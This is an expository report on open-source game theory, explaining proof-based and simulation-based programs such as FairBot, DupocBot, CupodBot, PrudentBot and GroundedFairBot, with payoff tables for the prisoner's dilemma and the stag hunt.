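Löb's theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "If there is a proof of this sentence, then X is true." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences in arithmetic.

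1. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. A computer can check that proof step by step, so there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of X.
2. By the theorem's assumption, X is true if it has a proof. So if there is a proof of Ψ, X is true.
3. That is exactly what Ψ claims, so steps 1 and 2 prove Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 2, X is true. Written out in full, this argument is a proof of X.

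Critch and colleagues wonder whether there is a more direct proof that starts with "This proof is a proof of X." They also imagine two institutions, each with a policy of cooperating once it has good evidence that the other will. After inspecting each other's rules and staff, their representatives sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement isn't binding, but anyone who reads it alongside the inspection records can see that it gives both sides the evidence their policies require.

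### Limiting the length of proofs

FairBot isn't quite a working program, because there are infinitely many possible proofs. If it searched through them all for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, it would never stop. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches only through proofs of up to k characters.

If k is very small, DupocBot defects against everybody. *OSGT is weird*, a post about these programs, points out that five characters are too few to prove anything, even about CooperateBot. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be plenty for a program that simple.

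A proof about what the search will find can be much shorter than k, the search's limit on proof length. The proof can treat k as a variable, establish the result for every large k at once, and then fill in the actual number, without going through the search step by step. Writing out a billion takes only 30 binary digits, so k grows much faster than the proof, and a large enough k lets the search reach it.

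Critch (2016) used this idea to prove a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose someone can prove that, for every k above some number, a statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then the statement has such a proof for every large enough k. DupocBot meets this condition when it plays against its copy, because it will find any proof of at most k characters that they cooperate, and then cooperate. So two DupocBots cooperate when k is large enough, though the theorem doesn't give a programmer a value of k that is sufficient.

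DupocBot also cooperates with many programs that work differently. Roughly, it cooperates with any program that cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation is easy to prove. DupocBot may still defect against a program that is certain to cooperate if that program's code is too complicated for DupocBot to find a proof in time.

Critch assumed that a proof can be shown to be valid in at most a fixed multiple of its own length. Duclaux and colleagues showed that a much weaker assumption is enough and proved that their own system satisfies it. They checked the work in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. This part took up 96,000 of their 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which language models wrote. Another 2026 project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, verified the results of all 45 pairings among nine programs. An automated system then found its own proofs for 40 of them.

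Trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long in practice, but the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. Critch and colleagues note that two DupocBots would cooperate in a fraction of a second if both tried the known proof of cooperation first. However, the bots' programmers would then have to agree on more details in advance, and the need for such agreement made CliqueBot fragile.

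### Payor's lemma

James Payor found an easier way to prove cooperation. Payor's lemma is:

If there is a proof of □(□X → X) → X, then there is a proof of X.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) takes X to be "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if □X → X, meaning that its members will cooperate if there is a proof that they will. The lemma assumes that a proof of trustworthiness is enough to make them cooperate.

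1. If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy, because an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its second half is.
2. So if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, there is also a proof that the group is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, everyone then cooperates. So if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, everyone does, which means that the group is trustworthy.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are a proof that the group is trustworthy. By assumption, everyone cooperates.

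In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the proof of cooperation takes about six lines of formal logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. The shorter proof also doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself.

In a two-player game, the corresponding program cooperates if it can prove that a proof of its own cooperation would imply that the other program cooperates. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that, without a limit on proof length, this rule is equivalent to FairBot's, though it sounds more sophisticated. Payor's lemma therefore gives a simpler explanation of why the programs cooperate, but not a new program.

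### What FairBot does for its author

These proofs don't depend on the payoffs, so two FairBots cooperate in the stag hunt as well as in the prisoner's dilemma. But a player's reasons for submitting FairBot differ between the two games. The next table compares FairBot's move with the best reply to the other program's move, assuming that FairBot finds a proof whenever the other program cooperates.

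| The other program's move | Prisoner's dilemma: FairBot's move | Best reply | Stag hunt: FairBot's move | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate / hunt stag** | Cooperate, for 3 | Defect, for 5 | Hunt stag, for 4 | Hunt stag, for 4 |
| **Defect / hunt hare** | Defect, for 2 | Defect, for 2 | Hunt hare, for 3 | Hunt hare, for 3 |

Whenever FairBot cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, it gives up the 2 it could gain by defecting. This is worthwhile for the player who submitted it if the other player also submitted FairBot. If she had submitted a program that defected, his FairBot would have found no proof of cooperation and would have defected too, so she would have got 2 instead of 3. FairBot therefore works as a commitment, as CliqueBot does.

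In the stag hunt, a hunter's best reply is to hunt stag if her partner does and hare otherwise, so she doesn't need a program to commit her to it. The proof gives her a reason to believe that her partner will hunt stag, even though his decision depends on what he can prove about hers.

### FairBot or always-hare

A cautious hunter might still prefer always-hare, which guarantees her at least the smaller of T and P. But in the standard stag hunt, where T and P are both 3, FairBot does at least as well as always-hare against every possible opponent.

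| What happens when the other program meets FairBot | FairBot earns | Always-hare earns against the same program |
|---|---|---|
| It hunts stag, and FairBot finds a proof | R = 4 | 3 |
| It hunts stag, but FairBot finds no proof | T = 3 | 3 |
| It hunts hare | P = 3 | 3 |

The other program may act differently against always-hare than against FairBot, but when T = P a hare hunter's payoff is the same either way. The fourth case, in which FairBot hunts stag alone, can't occur because the proof system is sound. FairBot therefore never earns less than always-hare would, and it earns more against always-stag, another FairBot, or any other program that it can prove will hunt stag with it. The argument also applies to DupocBot, as long as searching for a proof doesn't reduce its author's payoff.

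A hunter needs less trust to cooperate when she chooses a program instead of a move. When choosing a move, she should hunt stag only if she is more than 3/4 sure that her partner will too. But FairBot is a better choice than always-hare if there is any chance that the other program will provably hunt stag with it.

The prisoner's dilemma has no such guarantee. FairBot earns 1 more than DefectBot would against another FairBot, but 2 less against CooperateBot. A player who could face only these two opponents should prefer FairBot only if she thinks another FairBot is more than twice as likely as CooperateBot.

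The guarantee also fails in a stag hunt with T > P, such as the version in which hare hunters compete, with T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. Suppose the other player submits this program:

*If the other program's text is exactly always-hare, hunt stag; otherwise hunt hare.*

Always-hare earns 3 against this opponent. The opponent hunts hare against FairBot, so FairBot finds no proof that it will hunt stag. FairBot therefore hunts hare too and earns only 2.

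Such an opponent would be strange, because it hunts stag only with a program that is certain to hunt hare, which earns it 0. In this version of the game, FairBot earns 1 more than always-hare does against always-stag, and 2 more against another FairBot. Always-hare would therefore be the better choice only if the strange program were fairly common.

Barasz and colleagues point out that no program can do best against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that defects against one particular source code and cooperates with all others. They don't expect such opponents to arise naturally.

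### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw in the prisoner's dilemma and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if there are proofs of two things:

- The other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The other program defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with each of them, by the same kind of argument that shows two FairBots cooperate.

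The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds it as an axiom when searching for the second proof.

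People might object that defecting against a program that always cooperates is unfair. Barasz and colleagues reply that we too easily think of these programs as people. They describe someone with a cold who is deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital, with a small chance of a major outbreak there, but it didn't. Formally, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Yet nobody thinks she should cooperate with the virus by going out and infecting her friends.

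The reply is convincing for a true prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs already include any concern for the other player. But it depends on T being greater than R. In the stag hunt, the same behavior lowers PrudentBot's own payoff.

| Opponent | Prisoner's dilemma: FairBot | PrudentBot | Stag hunt: FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot / always-stag** | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **DefectBot / always-hare** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
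| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

PrudentBot gains T − R = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma by defecting against an unconditional cooperator. In the stag hunt, the same defection loses it R − T = 1 and leaves its partner with 0 instead of 4. A player in the prisoner's dilemma benefits from knowing whether the other program would still cooperate if hers defected, while in the stag hunt she only needs to know that the other program will hunt stag.

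Critch and colleagues suggest another possible benefit of PrudentBot. In a population of programs, it might drive out CooperateBots, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. This wouldn't help in the standard stag hunt, because always-hare earns 3 whether or not it meets always-stag programs.

The second test can also exclude programs that would make good partners. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if there is a proof that there is a proof that the other program cooperates. It cooperates with itself, and no program can exploit it. But PrudentBot's extra axiom isn't strong enough to prove that this program defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. Both lose the benefit of cooperating in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, PrudentBot's extra gains from defecting against CooperateBots may make up for this loss,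 but in the stag hunt there are no such gains.

A limit on proof length makes the test harder still. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot with such a limit. To cooperate with DupocBot, it has to prove, using no more symbols than DupocBot's own search allows, that DupocBot's search for a proof about DefectBot will fail.

The failure of a proof search sometimes has no proof within the search's own length limit. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. A proof system that proves only true statements contains no such proof, so the program defects. "This program defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof within the limit.

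Whether the limited PrudentBot cooperates with both DupocBot and its own copy or defects against both depends on how long it takes to prove that arithmetic contains no short contradictions, which is an open problem. In the stag hunt, its author would risk losing a shared stag by including a test that could never raise her payoff.

### What to do when the search fails

DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks friendlier. It defects only if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the other program defects against it. CupodBot therefore never exploits another program, but other programs can exploit it.

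If both programs could always find a proof of what the other would do, they would both copy the other's move. They differ only in what they do when the search fails. Two CupodBots defect against each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates by default.

Two CupodBots defect against each other for the same reason that two DupocBots cooperate. If there is a short enough proof that CupodBot defects against its copy, both copies will find it and defect. By the limited version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists once k is large enough. In both cases the search succeeds, so the programs never use their default move.

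Critch and colleagues take this as a warning for institutions that plan to become more open. Two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. Once they can read each other's rules, each could defect because it expects the other to. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions make their policies more like DupocBot's before becoming more open.

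DIMCID, another rule that looks cautious, does even worse. It defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a high enough limit, it defects against every program, even CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate. A proof of the implication would make DIMCID defect, and the implication would then be true simply because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. Since a proof would make the implication true, by Löb's theorem a proof exists. In the stag hunt, a player who submitted DIMCID to avoid hunting stag alone would in effect have submitted always-hare.

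### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and that CupodBot would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. There were three possibilities:

- DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and both cooperate.
- CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects, and both defect.
- Neither finds a proof, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

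Although the two programs look like mirror images, one search might succeed while the other fails, because the proof system they share might not be symmetric between cooperation and defection. For example, if claims about cooperation had shorter proofs than the corresponding claims about defection, DupocBot's search might succeed where CupodBot's failed.

Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 for a proof system that treats the moves symmetrically. Its axioms specify that one move is the number 0 and the other is the number 1, but not which is which. They assume that both programs have the same length limit.

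1. Take any valid proof and swap the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. The result is another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the two moves in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the reverse.
3. DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". Swapping both the moves and the programs turns this into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is the statement CupodBot tries to prove. So either both statements have a short enough proof or neither does.
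4. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. Both proofs would then have false conclusions, which is impossible in a sound system.
5. Neither search succeeds, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 3 is technically difficult because statements in arithmetic refer to programs by number, and swapping the symbols that stand for the moves wouldn't change an ordinary number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore constructed names for the programs that contain those symbols, so that the swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. They checked the whole proof in Lean. This result holds at every length limit, unlike the results for two DupocBots or two CupodBots.

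The programs never refer to payoffs, so they make the same moves in both games.

| Programs | Moves | Payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoffs in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | Both defect | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, DupocBot exploits CupodBot, and DupocBot's author gets the highest payoff in the table. In the stag hunt, CupodBot hunts stag alone while DupocBot takes a hare, because DupocBot can't prove within the limit that CupodBot will hunt stag. Both authors would have preferred to share the stag. If DupocBot's author had submitted always-stag instead, CupodBot would have found no proof of defection, and the two programs would have shared the stag.

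Suppose each player must choose either DupocBot or CupodBot, with a limit high enough for the results in the table to hold. In the prisoner's dilemma, DupocBot always does better than CupodBot, earning 3 instead of 0 against DupocBot and 5 instead of 2 against CupodBot. In the standard stag hunt, DupocBot earns 4 instead of 0 against DupocBot, and both programs earn 3 against CupodBot. DupocBot is therefore the safer choice in both games, even though CupodBot looks more cooperative.

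This changes if hare hunters help each other. With T = 2, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, DupocBot earns only 2 against CupodBot, because it hunts hare alone. Another CupodBot would earn 3 against CupodBot. Always-hare would too, because CupodBot can prove that always-hare will hunt hare, and so hunts hare itself. DupocBot's guarantee of doing at least as well as always-hare therefore fails when T is less than P, as well as when it is greater. If DupocBot and CupodBot are the only programs available, two CupodBots are now an equilibrium, and a player should choose DupocBot only if she thinks there is more than a 1/5 chance that her partner will. If the players chose moves directly instead of programs, each would need to think there was more than a 3/5 chance of the other hunting stag before doing so herself.

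## Programs that run each other

A program that receives another program's code doesn't have to prove anything about it. It can run the code and see what happens. The obvious rule is:

*Run the other program against me, and make the same move.*

This works against a program that chooses without running anything, such as CooperateBot or DefectBot. But if both players use this approach, her program runs his, his runs hers, and so on. No run can finish before the one inside it does, so neither program ever returns a move, although mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy the rule. Barasz and colleagues also point out this infinite regress.

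The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding a little chance:

*With a small probability e, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against me, and make the same move.*

The program's full name is the epsilon-grounded FairBot, or GroundedFairBot for short.

### One run, step by step

Suppose both players submit GroundedFairBot with e = 0.1. Each time the program runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1.

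1. Her program draws 0.62, so it runs his program.
2. This copy of his program draws 0.35, so it runs hers.
3. This copy of her program draws 0.04, so it cooperates.
4. The copy of his program makes the same move, and so does her real program.

His real program runs its own chain, with different random numbers and probably a different length. That chain also ends in cooperation, because the last run cooperates outright and all the others copy that move.

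Each run has a 10% chance of being the last, so a chain has 1/e = 10 runs on average, the real run and nine simulations. Only about one chain in 200 has more than 50 runs. The chains would still end if only one of the two programs had an e above zero.

Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The innermost run in GroundedFairBot's chain corresponds to the first round, and its real move corresponds to the last round.

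A small e leads to long chains of simulations. At e = 0.001, two copies need about a thousand runs each, even though the result is certain from the start. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also lists long running times as a drawback of the method. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld suggests that a program could check whether its opponent is another GroundedFairBot and, if so, work out the result without the simulations. The advantage of simulation is that it works on programs too opaque to prove anything about, such as large neural networks.

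### How large e can be

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, DefectBot gets 5 when GroundedFairBot cooperates outright, which happens with probability e, and 2 when GroundedFairBot runs DefectBot and copies its defection. DefectBot's average is 5e + 2(1 − e) = 2 + 3e. Mutual cooperation gives 3, so two GroundedFairBots are an equilibrium only if e is at most 1/3. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, DefectBot averages 1 + 3e, so *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a limit of 2/3.

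A player could also submit a program that defects only occasionally. GroundedFairBot can't reliably catch this, because its simulation uses new random numbers and may produce a different move from the one the program makes in the game. In the 5, 3, 2, 0 dilemma, a player who defects with probability d gains 2d from her own defections and loses 3(1 − e)d from her partner's, so the limit on e is 1/3 whether she defects occasionally or always.

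In other dilemmas, the limit on e can depend on how often the other program defects. If P is 1 instead of 2, DefectBot earns 1 + 4e, so always defecting is unprofitable as long as e is at most 1/2. But at e = 0.4, a program that defects one time in six averages about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. To make every rate of defection unprofitable, e again has to be at most 1/3.

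In the standard stag hunt, two GroundedFairBots are an equilibrium for any e above zero, as is every pair of programs that hunt stag together. The size of e matters only if the partner submits a different program. Against always-hare, GroundedFairBot hunts stag alone with probability e, so it earns 3(1 − e) on average. Always-hare or DupocBot would earn 3 in its place, which is 3e more.

Suppose a hunter's partner will submit either always-hare or a program that hunts stag with GroundedFairBot. The hunter should prefer GroundedFairBot to always-hare if the chance that her partner submits the cooperative program is above 3e/(1 + 3e).

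| e | Average runs in a chain | Prisoner's dilemma: DefectBot earns against GroundedFairBot | Stag hunt: GroundedFairBot earns against always-hare | Confidence needed to prefer it to always-hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.03 | 2.97 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 75% |

At e = 1 the program always hunts stag, and the hunter needs the same 75% confidence as when she picks her own move. A lower e reduces the confidence she needs but increases the running time.

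### Starting with hare

If the program instead hunts hare with probability e and otherwise copies the other program's move, two such programs both hunt hare and each player gets 3. This is because hare is the only move either program makes without copying.

This pair isn't an equilibrium if e is below 1/4. If a player switches to always-stag, her partner's program hunts stag whenever it runs hers, which happens with probability 1 − e. She then averages 4(1 − e), which is more than 3. If her partner's program were always-hare, it would still hunt hare after she switched.

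At e = 0.1, though, her program does better than always hunting hare only if it hunts stag more than 83% of the time. A program that hunts stag half the time would average only 2.4, because its own move and the move her partner's program copies come from separate random draws.

The worst combination is one program that starts with stag and one that starts with hare. With e = 0.1 for both, each chain ends in stag or hare about equally often, depending on which program stops it. The two chains are independent, so the players make different moves about half the time. Their average payoffs are 2.42 and 2.58, less than they would get if both hunted hare.

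In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that start by defecting get 2 each. Switching to CooperateBot earns 3(1 − e), which is more than 2 if e is below 1/3.

When programs simulate each other, the starting move passes up the chain of simulations unchanged. Two programs that search for proofs make the opposite of their default move, if their searches can be long enough.

| Program | Move it makes without learning what the other does | What two copies do |
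|---|---|---|
| GroundedFairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| GroundedFairBot that starts by defecting | Defect | Defect |
| DupocBot | Defect | Cooperate |
| CupodBot | Cooperate | Defect |

In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan compares the search for a proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which makes it important to search for the good outcome.

### Meeting other kinds of program

Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof two sides of the same coin, because a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. The two kinds of program can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows this for GroundedFairBot and FairBot:

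1. If there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, GroundedFairBot cooperates too, either outright or by copying.
3. So if there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate.

CupodBot cooperates with GroundedFairBot as well. GroundedFairBot always has some chance of cooperating, so a sound system can't prove that it will defect.

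PrudentBot requires a proof that its partner is certain to defect against DefectBot. GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability e, so PrudentBot defects against it. Both cooperate if PrudentBot instead requires only that its partner defect against DefectBot with probability at least p, for some p no higher than 1 − e.

Like FairBot, GroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which Filan considers a weakness. Oesterheld replies that whether this is a weakness depends on who wrote the opponent. An author who knows the theory might choose at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot, followed by a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, and so on. A program that exploits CooperateBot then loses the cooperation of the next program on the list. Oesterheld would exploit a careless author's CooperateBot.

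It is difficult for a program to exploit CooperateBot, which always cooperates, by simulating it. The program would have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, and it isn't clear what running the opponent against "a version of me that defects" would mean. This problem doesn't arise in the stag hunt, because the best reply to a program that always hunts stag is to hunt stag too.

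### Three or more players

With three players, a program might run both of the others and cooperate if they both do. But each run then starts two more with probability 1 − e, so for e below 1/2 new runs start faster than old ones finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such a program halts with probability at most e/(1 − e), which is one in nine when e = 0.1.

Sometimes a program only needs to run one of the others, chosen at random, and copy its move. The paper gives a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2. If all three players submit this program, they cooperate, and nobody gains by switching to another program as long as e is at most 1/3.

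Three hunters who all submit this program would also get their stag. But if the stag needs all three and one submits always-hare, the other two each do worse than a single GroundedFairBot would against always-hare, because each may run the other's program instead of the hare hunter's and copy a stag hunter. At e = 0.1, each hunts stag 18% of the time and loses about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.3 in the two-player game.

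Copying a randomly chosen player fails when punishment must target whoever defected first, because one player's defection doesn't show whether he started it or was punishing someone else.

To avoid these problems, the paper gives each program a list of random numbers. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. If the count is three, for example, it runs all the programs, including itself, with one, two and three numbers removed from the front of the list. The shorter lists give the simulated programs lower counts, so every chain of simulations ends within three steps. This creates an imaginary repeated game in which a program has access to every earlier round. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and saving their results keeps the average running time finite.

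### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare their texts can sustain any outcome of independent choices in which each player gets at least what she could secure against hostile partners. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* examines how many of these outcomes programs can sustain if they use the others' code only by running it.

If all the programs receive the same list of random numbers, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player strictly more than that minimum. They can also use the list to coordinate their moves. If each program has its own list, each simulates a different history, so their punishments may not match.

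The paper's example is three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. The other two can prevent this by both hiring lawyers, which gives everyone 9, but one lawyer alone does not stop a defector. Suppose a pirate defects three-quarters of the time, and each of the others hires a lawyer three-quarters of the time in response. Without a shared list of random numbers, they both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the defector averages 10.75, more than the 10 from full cooperation. The paper proves that no programs of this kind can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers, as long as they can't punish others by refusing to halt. Exactly which outcomes they can sustain is still unknown.

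Repeated simulation can help catch occasional cheating. Suppose Alice has $3 and can send it to Bob, who receives $6 and should return $4. If her program runs his once and sends the money if he is honest, Bob gains by cheating 10% of the time. He averages $2.40 when she sends the money, which happens 90% of the time, so his overall average is 0.9 × $2.40 = $2.16, compared with $2 if he is always honest. If her program runs his twice and requires honesty both times, his average falls to 0.81 × $2.40 = $1.94. Alice's program can safely run Bob's twice because his doesn't run hers. If both programs ran each other twice without coordinating their random numbers, they might never halt.

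Programs that run each other don't need shared random numbers when each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the 5, 3, 2, 0 dilemma. In that dilemma, they can sustain any outcome of independent choices that gives both players more than 2, including lopsided outcomes like the ones similarity scores allow. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about such theorems because they allow many bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the standard stag hunt, no outcome that simulation adds is better for either hunter than sharing the stag, and each is worse for at least one of them.

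## Eight programs scored under both payoff tables

Duclaux and colleagues worked out the moves in all 36 pairings of eight programs, including each program paired with its own copy. Some of the programs run the other program, while others search for proofs about it. The same eight programs appeared in their study of visibility, but here each receives the other's exact code. None of the programs refers to payoffs, so the same moves can be scored first as a prisoner's dilemma and then as a stag hunt.

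| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot (always-stag) | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot (always-hare) | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Runs the other program against CooperateBot and makes the same move |
| DBot | Runs the other program against DefectBot and makes the opposite move |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the other program would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
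| EBot | Defects if the other program would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |
| DupocBot | Defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects against it |

The next table sorts each program's eight possible opponents, including its own copy, by the outcome of their game. The results assume that the proof-searching programs all have the same large limit on proof length. The starred entries also depend on an unsolved problem about proofs.

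| Program | Both cooperate | Only this program cooperates | Only the opponent cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, DupocBot, CupodBot | DefectBot, DBot, EBot | None | None |
| **DefectBot** | None | None | CooperateBot, DBot | DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot, CupodBot |
| **TitForTatBot** | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DupocBot, CupodBot | OBot | DBot, EBot | DefectBot |
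| **DBot** | CupodBot | DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot* | CooperateBot | DBot |
| **OBot** | CooperateBot | None | TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot | DefectBot, OBot, DupocBot, CupodBot |
| **EBot** | EBot, CupodBot | TitForTatBot, OBot, DupocBot* | CooperateBot, DBot | DefectBot |
| **DupocBot** | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DupocBot | None | DBot*, EBot*, CupodBot | DefectBot, OBot |
| **CupodBot** | CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot | DupocBot | None | DefectBot, OBot, CupodBot |

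For example, when TitForTatBot meets OBot, it runs OBot against CooperateBot. OBot cooperates because CooperateBot cooperates with everybody, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot. OBot runs TitForTatBot against both constant programs and finds that TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot. OBot therefore defects while TitForTatBot cooperates.

Twelve pairs end in mutual cooperation. CooperateBot is in five of them, with a copy of itself, TitForTatBot, OBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. TitForTatBot is in three more, with a copy of itself, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four are CupodBot with DBot, CupodBot with EBot, EBot with a copy of itself, and DupocBot with a copy of itself. Both programs defect in 11 of the remaining pairs, and only one defects in the other 13.

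### The prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, as in the study of visibility. The table shows what the player who wrote each row's program earns. The last column is her average payoff if her opponent's program is equally likely to be any of the eight.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
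| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.625 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.375 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.875 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 | 1.875 |
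| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.875 |

DefectBot has the second-lowest average, even though defecting is the dominant move, because five of the other seven programs defect against it. It exploits only CooperateBot and DBot.

Of the twelve cooperating pairs, only two DupocBots are an equilibrium. In each of the others, a player can raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by switching programs:

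- Against CooperateBot, she can switch to DefectBot. This rules out five pairs.
- Against TitForTatBot, she can switch to OBot. This rules out three more.
- Against CupodBot, she can switch to DupocBot, which rules out CupodBot's pairs with DBot and EBot.
- Against EBot, she can switch to TitForTatBot, which rules out the pair of EBots.

No program on the list earns more than 2 against DupocBot. The only other pure equilibrium is DefectBot against DefectBot, where neither player can gain by switching because no program earns more than 0 against DefectBot.

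### The stag hunt

The next table shows the scores for the same moves under the standard stag hunt payoffs, R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 0. These scores are this report's own calculation. Duclaux and colleagues didn't score the programs in a stag hunt.

| | Stag | Hare | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-stag** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
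| **Always-hare** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.125 |
| **DBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0* | 4 | 1.25 |
| **OBot** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.125 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0* | 4 | 2.125 |
| **DupocBot** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3* | 3 | 3* | 4 | 3 | 3.375 |
| **CupodBot** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3.125 |

All twelve cooperating pairs are now equilibria, because each player earns 4, the highest payoff. The only other pure equilibrium is always-hare with itself. When two players don't both hunt stag, each earns at most 3. A player facing any program except always-hare could then earn 4 by switching to another program on the list, so the pair is an equilibrium only if both programs are always-hare.

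Two CupodBots, for instance, both hunt hare and earn 3 each. If one player submits always-stag instead, the remaining CupodBot finds no proof that its opponent will hunt hare, so it hunts stag and both players get 4. If the players chose moves directly, a player who switched from hare to stag would hunt stag alone and get 0.

Both programs hunt hare in 11 pairs, but the only equilibrium among these is the pair in which both programs always hunt hare, because neither program responds to the other's code. Even in that pair, one player could switch to DupocBot and still get 3, and her partner would then do better by switching to DupocBot too.

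| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
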